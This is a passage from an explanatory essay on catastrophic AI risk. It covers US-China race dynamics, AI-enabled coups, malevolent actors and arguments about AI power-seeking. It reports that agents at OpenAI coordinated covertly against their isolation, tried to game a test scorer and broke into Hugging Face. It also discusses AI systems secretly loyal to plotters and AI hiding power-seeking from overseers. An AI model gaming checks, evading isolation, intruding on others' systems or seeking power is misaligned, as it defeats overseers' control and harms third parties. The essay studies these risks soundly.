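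The opposite happens in the second row. Accelerating alone there means a loss of 12 when AGI arrives, so it is worth giving up some income in the meantime to avoid that loss, up to 1.3 per round if the chance of arrival is 10% and up to 12 if it is 50%. Whether short timelines encourage racing or restraint therefore depends on how dangerous governments think acceleration is.

Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side accelerates even once. This threat can sustain joint caution if AGI is distant enough and both countries benefit more from joint caution in the meantime than from joint acceleration. But the threat only works if each country can detect the other's acceleration, which is why the RAND researchers strongly emphasize verification.

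The model assumes that both countries have the same beliefs and the same amount to gain. But one government may fear the danger much less than the other, and, as with companies, that can be enough to start a race. The model also assumes that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, which may make joining a race look more attractive than it is.

### What states know about their rivals

In the second row of the table, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure (18 divided by 30) that its rival will do the same. Inspections that raised its confidence from 50% to 70% would make holding back its best choice, even though the prize and the danger stayed the same. Abraham and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as part of the research on how changing what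 rivals know can promote cooperation.

The gap between the rivals also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose technical knowledge grows at random. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a safer version now, or use a more powerful version now that is more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

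The weaker state waits if enmity is moderate or if it is hopelessly behind, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the weaker state is only a little behind, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner just behind the leaders may take a short cut.

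This complicates the case for restricting a rival's access to chips. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead always lets the leader be more careful. In the newer one, restrictions that leave a hostile rival slightly behind may be more dangerous than no restrictions, while restrictions that leave it far behind may be safer than either. Nobody knows whether the American restrictions will leave China slightly behind or far behind.

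Safety research can increase the danger in this model too, because a small improvement in safety may tempt states to use a more powerful version of the technology. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger, and this point comes earlier when enmity is high.

### How theft shortens a lead

The case for racing assumes that the winner can keep its lead, but a trained model is a file of numbers, and a spy who copies it saves the rival the whole cost of training. Employees can also take what they know about training methods to a competitor. Rendall and his co-authors cite *Against racing to AGI* and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

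If a country is a year ahead but its rival steals each new model three months after it is trained, the country's usable lead is only three months. That leaves the leading country in Aschenbrenner's argument with much less time to spend on safety. In RAND's model, theft raises B, because the loser gets more of the benefit. If B rises from 40 to 70 in the first row of the table, the gain from accelerating falls from 18 to 9, which is less than the cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

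Theft can harm safety, though, because the thief gets the model without the people who know its faults, and may remove its safeguards. A developer that tightens security to prevent theft may also share less with outside safety researchers. A stolen model would come too late if the leader had already used its advantage, and would be of limited use if the thief lacked the chips to run many copies. Theft weakens the case for racing most when the leader needs a long time to turn its lead into military power.

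### Attacking before the rival wins

A state that believes the first premise of the argument for racing has a reason to attack a rival that is about to win. States have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. A race could therefore cause a catastrophe even if nobody built superintelligence.

Suppose a government sees a chance w that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, and a strike has a chance s of preventing this. The strike also has a chance n of starting a nuclear war, which the government considers five times as bad as being dominated. Attacking then pays if w × s is greater than 5 × n. With s at 60% and w at 10%, the government would attack only if the risk of nuclear war were below 1.2%. If an intelligence explosion were visibly under way and w rose to 90%, it would accept a risk of up to 10.8%. (These numbers are invented, and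 a government that valued other countries' citizens would accept less.)

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI, with cyberattacks at first and strikes on data centres if necessary. They hope this threat will act as a deterrent, since no state should try if every state expects sabotage. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

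Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large project, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think war is more likely once an intelligence explosion is evident, when a state might risk nuclear war as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

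Deterring states from building superintelligence is difficult because the training run that produces it may look much like the one before, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. States that wait for clear evidence may act too late, but acting on weak evidence may mean attacking a project that posed no threat. States that fear sabotage will also hide or harden their data centres, which makes it harder to verify an agreement.

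War could also start without a deliberate plan. Both sides might overestimate their strength, because nobody can reliably compare AI capabilities. A weaker state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike might let AI decide when to launch them. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. The extreme outcome in these cases would be a nuclear war that kills a large share of humanity, which could happen without anyone losing control of an AI.

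A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is less likely to attack another state's data centres to prevent it, but it also has no reason to guard against losing control of it.

### What governments did in 2026

President Trump's public statements closely match the argument for racing. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that those raising the dangers talked about "things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). On 26 September he compared the fears to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming. He also rejected combining AI efforts with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

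His government still asked the companies for some precautions. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the head of the US intelligence services, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead.

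On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company's board committee should also meet by the end of January to review compliance. None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the US government gives up none of its lead. The auditors might still be useful later, because an international agreement would need people who know how to inspect an AI company.

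The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which went further than Trump had suggested. Just before his September summit with President Xi Jinping, he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which match almost word for word except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI".

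US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could be useful even if both countries keep racing. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese systems, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick message might keep China from mistaking the incident for an attack by the US government.

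When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so it is a good source for the message Beijing wants to send, but not for what Chinese laboratories do.

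Bessent reported a more specific agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the interview described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower promise. Either version would reduce the danger of an automated war if both sides kept to it, but neither restricts the development of more capable AI. It would also be hard to verify from outside that a human had made a decision rather than approved an AI's.

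Chip policy is the strongest evidence that the race continues. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that China was ordering few of the second-tier chips it may still buy, because it wants to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them. The restrictions may preserve the American lead for years, but they also give China a reason to stop depending on a supplier that could one day help enforce a slowdown.

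By December, the governments had thus agreed to measures that required neither side to give up much of its position. That fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it would also fit the early stage of a trust dilemma, in which rivals start with small promises because they can't yet check whether large ones are being kept.

Pressure to do more may come from voters. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI as Concerns Mount* (2026). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the Democrats, who retake Congress in 2027, want action against AI's worst harms. Wanting to stay in power could therefore give an elected government a reason to slow down,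 even if it fears China as much as before. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed to limit training runs and let inspectors verify the limits, it would be the first step that required the United States to risk part of its lead.

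## People and groups who might choose a dangerous course

Even if most companies and governments are cautious, one person or a small group could cause an extreme outcome. Some people want power over everyone else, some want mass death, some would welcome AI replacing humanity, and some mean well but misjudge what they are doing. A coup fails if too many people refuse to help, but AI could make coups more likely by reducing the number of helpers they need. A terrorist attack or a mistake may need only one person, and AI could make these more likely too by increasing the number of people who can do great harm alone.

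### People who want power

Suppose a plot needs 20 officers and officials, and each has a 90% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is 59%.

Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when the security forces come to expect success. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, soldiers can hardly tell whether a coup under way is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore seize radio stations. According to War on the Rocks, they should announce that they have already won instead of justifying the coup. If enough people believe the announcement, a small part of an army can win even when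 most soldiers would prefer the old government.

Coup attempts often succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Only 12 of the attempts were in Europe, and four of those succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 attempts since 1950, or about one per country every 25 years. Africa alone had ten successful coups in the five years to December 2025, according to Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*.

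These figures don't measure lasting rule, because Powell and Thyne count a coup as a success if the plotters hold power for seven days. The figures also leave out plots that never led to a visible attempt, so someone considering a coup has a much lower chance of succeeding than 50%.

Of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, soldiers led most and civilians only a few (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023, *Coup leaders*). A civilian who can't win the army's support usually fails. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he couldn't win support throughout the military. With an automated army that obeyed him personally, he would not have needed that support.

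In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how AI could help a person or small group seize power. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one person, loyalties that developers hide in a system, and a small group having exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson explained the reasoning in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025). He thinks AI especially increases the danger of an *executive coup*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one by one. He gives the example of Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader could use superior AI to outmanoeuvre opponents and replace officials who object to surveillance with AI systems that carry it out. American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect the same of their comrades, but current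 law might allow the government to build military robots that simply follow the president's orders.

The coup statistics are a poor guide to this danger. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events from their list because the leader who seized extra power was already in office. Davidson considers this kind of coup the most plausible in a mature democracy, so the rarity of other kinds there offers little reassurance.

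Davidson warns that building military AI to refuse illegal orders may not be a sufficient safeguard. If 10% of the systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% are designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% can win. The 90% would have to defend the government, so somebody has to decide in advance when AI systems may use force on their own judgement.

Another objection is that soldiers alone can't run a country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many people were unhappy with its rule. AI would weaken this kind of resistance only if it could also do the work of the people who resist, so a coup with a robot army but an ordinary economy could still fail. A ruler who dismissed everyone who might refuse an order would also have nobody left to stop the AI if it ceased to obey, which should frighten a prudent plotter but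 might not deter a reckless one.

### Do ruthless people reach power more often?

OpenAI's founders feared that a rival, or one of their own group, might become a dictator. How bad such a dictatorship would be depends on the dictator. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that the most dangerous leaders combine a lack of empathy with manipulativeness, self-importance and pleasure in cruelty. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples, and fear that future technology could let such a ruler stay in power indefinitely. Any of the three would have been disastrous as the world's permanent ruler, even though none of them wanted to destroy it.

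The evidence on whether such traits help people rise is mixed. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and executives whom companies had chosen for development programmes. About 4% reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, several times the share in the general population, but that was only eight people, and the companies weren't a random sample. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined many such studies in 2019 and found only a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured people's personalities before they started their careers, then measured their power at work more than a decade later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had not gained more power than others, because their poor relationships with colleagues had cancelled out the advantage of being aggressive.

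A weak advantage can matter if it applies repeatedly. Suppose 1% of people have these traits and are 1.5 times as likely as others to win each of five promotions. They would then make up 7% of those at the top. If the advantage is zero, as Anderson's results suggest for ordinary workplaces, their share stays at 1%.

Nobody has comparable data on people who seek absolute power. There have been few dictators, researchers can't diagnose them reliably from a distance, and rising through a violent party is unlike rising through a company. But Anderson's result shows why AI might matter. If bad relationships hold ruthless people back because they need colleagues, AI that replaces those colleagues would remove the obstacle. Althaus and Baumann propose better tests for malevolent traits, but the tests would have to work on people skilled at deceiving testers. Institutions that no single person can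 control would help even if the tests fail.

### People who want mass death

Researchers have paid much more attention to dangerous technologies than to the people who might use them. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, called the lack of discussion surprising. Torres's later chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four aims that such people might have: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to start an apocalyptic war, or to cause extinction. ("Omnicidal" means wanting to kill everyone.)

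People who might choose a dangerous course have different aims, which affect what they would do. Someone who hates industrial society may want survivors to live without it. A sect that expects a final war usually expects its own members to survive. Even people who want humanity to go extinct may oppose killing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children and rejects violence.

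The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group with both murderous intentions and considerable resources. It had thousands of members, a great deal of money and trained scientists, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied Armageddon. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people at the time and injuring thousands. The cult had also tried to use biological weapons, but killed nobody with them as far as anyone knows. A study led by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, found that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start its weapons programmes but distorted how it developed and judged them.

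Even the case of Aum Shinrikyo doesn't clearly show an attempt to kill everyone. Asahara apparently ordered the subway attack to disrupt an expected police raid, and he promised that his followers would survive the final war. Aum is better evidence that a group would accept a very large number of deaths.

Individuals also rarely have both the intent to do great harm and the competence to carry it out. The mathematician Ted Kaczynski spent 17 years on a bombing campaign against industrial society and killed three people. His mathematical talent was of little use in the campaign, and because he worked alone in secret, he had no one to help him. Most people who spend years learning the relevant skills also gain careers, friends and colleagues, which give them reasons not to kill and make a plot harder to hide.

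AI could weaken that protection. A capable model could replace some of the training an attacker needs and some of the accomplices who might otherwise have gone to the police. It wouldn't supply the materials or remove the need for physical trials, so advice alone shouldn't make every would-be killer competent. But some people already have dangerous access through their work. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, acting alone and using only the skills of his profession, deliberately crashed his aircraft, killing himself and 149 others.

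The deadliest terrorist attack so far, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. A tenth of humanity is about 280,000 times that number. The historical record is therefore good evidence that terrorist groups usually fail with the tools they have had, but weak evidence about what they could do with much better ones.

### People who would welcome AI in humanity's place

Some respected researchers regard the end of human dominance as progress. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from reward, has said that "we should not resist succession" to AI. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside quote him in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why he thinks succession is inevitable:

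1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

The fourth premise is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people don't run most countries, although the gap between people and a superintelligence could be far larger than the gaps among people. The first describes the present, which agreements could change. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen, and it could still be terrible. Sutton allows for succession by enhanced humans as well as by AI, and he hasn't proposed killing anyone. He thinks of AI as humanity's offspring and sees no reason to keep greater beings subservient.

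The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if this takes comparatively little sacrifice. He argues that artificial beings could have better lives than humans and would make better use of the planet's resources, and concludes that "we should engineer our extinction". The paper is a philosophical argument, not a plan, and the extinction it defends could happen peacefully if people stopped having children.

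The argument works only if AI systems have lives that can go well or badly. Nick Bostrom uses the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a future with technological wonders but no one conscious to enjoy them. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI system is conscious, so someone acting on the argument could mistakenly replace eight billion people with systems that experience nothing. The argument also depends on the view that people matter only for the quality of life on the planet, regardless of who lives it. Most people would object that their own children aren't interchangeable with happier strangers.

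Similar views may exist among people with more power to act on them. Elon Musk says that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Musk is not a neutral source, but the physicist Max Tegmark has given a similar account of an argument between the two. The founders of *effective accelerationism*, an online movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress, wrote in 2022 that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", though some people who use the label mainly want cheap energy and fewer rules.

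Holding such a view doesn't make someone a danger, and no known catastrophe has come from it. The more realistic worry is that a developer who doesn't much mind losing control of AI will spend less on preventing it. They might also refuse to shut down an AI system, or help it escape its restrictions, out of sympathy for it.

### Well-meaning people who misjudge

The unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several states decides for everyone, also applies to individuals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that it arises even when everyone in the group wants the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may pay too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

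Suppose five people each have a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a beneficial one, and the same chance of the opposite mistake. If their errors are independent, the outcome depends heavily on the rule they use to decide whether to proceed.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial project goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
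| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote prevents most harmful projects here and blocks few good ones. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before they act. Effective Altruism Concepts lists several ways to do this, from formal votes to talking with others first. It also mentions the introduction of rabbits to Australia, one decision that affected a whole continent.

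In 1997 the New Zealand government refused permission to import a virus that kills rabbits, and within weeks somebody had smuggled it in. A single person who disagreed strongly enough could make the refusal ineffective. The government later allowed farmers to use the virus, so the smuggler could claim to have been right.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history against the principle of conformity. It quotes Bostrom and his co-authors' concession that past experience doesn't clearly support the principle, since people who defied the majority often brought about progress. This is a good objection for science and politics in general, but it has less force when the harm is irreversible. A group can later reverse a mistaken decision to reject a useful technology, but not a decision to build an uncontrollable one. A developer who releases a model's weights can't reverse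 that decision either, because nobody can recall the copies.

The protection that voting offers also depends on people making errors independently. If all five people trust the same faulty safety test, they may all approve a dangerous system. And if most of a group profits from going ahead, pressure to conform gives a worried member a reason to keep quiet.

### When many people can each do it

If N people each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

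1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of people (N) | Probability for each (p) | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 63% |

Even if each person is very unlikely to choose a dangerous course, the probability that someone in a large group will do so can be high. Risk also accumulates over time, so a 10% risk each year becomes about 65% over ten years. When an AI system has enough users, someone will try almost anything with it. In 2023 an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an agent based on GPT-4, to destroy humanity. The agent searched the web for weapons, posted on Twitter and harmed nobody. It was probably a joke or a stunt, but a more capable system might have caused harm whatever the user's motive.

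The formula easily misleads, though, because all three of its assumptions can be false.

People's chances of success may not be independent, because whether an attack can work at all may depend on facts that are the same for everyone. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the technology is useless for mass killing, and a 1% chance that it gives each of 1,000 people a 10% probability of success. Each person's average chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 1%, compared with 63% if their chances were independent. Imitation can instead raise the risk over time, since one successful attack may encourage others.

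A million people may have equal access to a model, but few of them want to kill, fewer have the materials, and some who want to kill couldn't follow good instructions. Multiplying the number of users by an average probability hides these differences. If only three users have both the intent and the means, the risk depends on how likely those three are to succeed.

The 63% applies only if there is no defence. If police, vaccines or safeguards in the models stop 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, it falls to 10%, and if they stop 99%, it falls to 1%. But one flaw in a widely used safeguard may let every attacker through at once.

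Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains how wider access to destructive technology could increase the danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Even if no more people had wanted to destroy a city, everyone who did would have been able to.

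His argument has three conditions: states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives are so varied that at least a few would choose destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. If all three continue to hold and people keep inventing, he thinks a technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely. He counts an event as devastation if it kills roughly 15% or more of the world's population, so his hypothesis includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

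Nobody knows whether the urn contains such a ball. Technologies can also strengthen defences, and the order in which they arrive matters a lot. A vaccine ready before a pathogen spreads could limit a possible catastrophe to a local outbreak. Bostrom's hypothesis describes what would follow if defences failed, but it can't tell us how likely that is.

Bostrom's most drastic remedies are extremely effective policing, including surveillance of nearly everyone, and much stronger global government. He acknowledges that either could help a would-be dictator take or keep power. Limiting access to AI involves a similar conflict. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the model's hacking abilities. But Davidson worries about this kind of situation, where a few people have a capability that nobody else can match.

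The conflict between preventing misuse and preventing a monopoly on power is smaller if a few groups have access, rather than one group or everyone. Suppose a dangerous model is available to 20 organisations that check each other, including courts, opposition parties and rival companies, and each has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The total chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2%, and no single faction has a monopoly. Opening the model to a million people, each with the same 0.01% chance, would make a catastrophe almost certain, while giving it only to one president would leave everyone else relying on that president's character.

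## AI systems as actors, compared with powerful humans

An AI system might also take power without any ruler, terrorist or developer wanting it to. The usual argument is that the system would have a goal that power would help it reach, even if it didn't hate people or enjoy power.

### Why almost any goal could lead to power-seeking

The argument has four steps:

1. Some future AI systems will make and carry out plans towards goals, using an accurate picture of how the world works.
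2. Whatever the goal, a system will usually achieve more of it if it stays in operation, has more money and computing power, and nobody interferes with it or changes its goal.
3. A system that plans well will recognise this.
4. Unless its goals or its training prevent it, the system will therefore try to secure these advantages, even against people who want to stop it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the second step: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Researchers call the idea *instrumental convergence*, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means.

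Carlsmith, whose estimate of the risk by 2070 relies on this argument, regards it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. He cites an early example in its favour, in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the playing area, and the hiders locked away ramps that only the seekers could use. But this was a simple simulation, and nobody was trying to discourage such behaviour.

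Alex Turner and colleagues formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They proved that in many simplified environments, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one final outcome, and staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If the values of the ten outcomes are random, shutdown is best only 10% of the time.

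In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) uses the same counting to challenge this argument. He replaces the shutdown outcome with 90 harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep, and lets the agent move freely among them but never leave. In the example above, the best outcome would then involve sheep 91% of the time. If agents behave like this, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they don't, because a sensible agent would see that the 90 outcomes hardly differ, then counting outcomes is little help in predicting what agents will do.

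A real system also gets its goals from training rather than at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of the objection, but the proof assumes that the agent learns such a goal, and nobody knows how well that describes a language model.

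Thorstad mainly objects that the argument moves too quickly between three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it until humanity is permanently disempowered. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith points out that people's interest in power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This explains why people with few opportunities seem unambitious, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because picking up the cheque harms nobody. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the narrower claim that instrumental convergence will predict AI systems' behaviour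 better if they get chances to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand human values too well to pursue one goal at any cost. Carlsmith's reply to this kind of argument is that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Punishing power-seeking whenever people see it may not help, because it can teach a system to seek power only where nobody is watching.

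### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 shows what agents did, rather than what a model said it would do. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 of the 1,200 agents eventually joined the attack. METR believes they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

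This supports the second and third steps of the argument, since the agents treated access to another company's systems as a means to a passing score. It also weakens the reassurance from GPT-4o's answer, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. But METR describes no attempt to gain lasting power. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was trying only to pass its own task.

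The evidence about motives has limits because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it says such agents are often unreliable.

### How the strong have treated the weak

People who expect the worst from a powerful AI often point to what powerful humans have done. Vikings raided coasts that couldn't defend themselves, and feudal lords lived off their serfs. Humans also decide the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

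The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, draws a more hopeful lesson from similar history. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. He then weakens humanity's position step by step:

- **People can punish theft.** If punishing costs them less than putting up with the theft, the threat is credible and the AI trades instead.
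- **They can't punish, but can move to a rival AI's territory.** A patient AI then takes less, so that they stay.
- **They can't leave.** A dominant AI that plans far ahead still taxes people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything produce little the next year.
- **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson bases this case on research about traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

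He concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

The third case depends largely on what the AI could do with people's land and mines if it took them over. The table uses invented figures for the AI's income.

| What the AI does | First year | Each later year | Total after 2 years | Total after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
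| Taxes people | 30 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| Takes everything, and still needs human labour | 100 | 5 | 105 | 145 |
| Takes everything, and can do the work itself | 100 | 40 | 140 | 460 |

If the AI needs human labour, Thompson is right that patience protects people, because taxing them brings in more than taking everything from the fourth year onwards. But if the AI can do the work itself and get more from the land than the tax would bring, taking everything is better over any period, and the advantage grows the further ahead the AI looks. Thompson assumes that theft always reduces later income below what a tax would bring. He argues from comparative advantage that even an AI that is better at mining might leave it to people, because its computing power is worth more on other tasks.

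If the concern includes disempowerment, Thompson is also more optimistic than his outcomes justify, because people who live under a rational autocrat survive but don't govern themselves. He applies his model to slavery, where a patient AI would give its slaves food and healthcare to keep them productive. He infers that an AI would be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it within six months may have very little time to act. Thompson himself warns that designing AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a way to reduce power-seeking, could make theft more attractive.

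### When the strong no longer need the weak

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates how much protection people get from being useful to an AI. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI leaves them that share and they cooperate, it can produce 90 units with the rest. If it could produce only 80 units without them, it has a reason to leave them their share. If it could produce 95 without them, an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to do so. Comparative advantage therefore isn't enough to protect people, because what they contribute also has to be worth more than the resources they use.

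A group that is useful to an AI may still get very little from it. If several groups can supply the same thing, they underbid each other, and an AI with a strong bargaining position pays only what it must to keep them working. Being useful protects whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to everyone else.

Growth reduces the share of resources needed to support people. In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes resources in human hands 100 times as productive, people need only 1% of all resources to be as well off as before. The AI then has reason to keep sharing resources with people until it can produce more than 99% as much without them. Once it needs no human help, it gets nothing in return for even that 1%.

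People could also protect themselves by threatening damage. If they could destroy 15 of the AI's 100 units of output, the AI would do better to leave them 10% than to lose the 15 units. If output grew to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 15, the threat would justify leaving them at most 1.5%. Mohseni assumes that this deterrence weakens as AI improves, but doesn't prove it.

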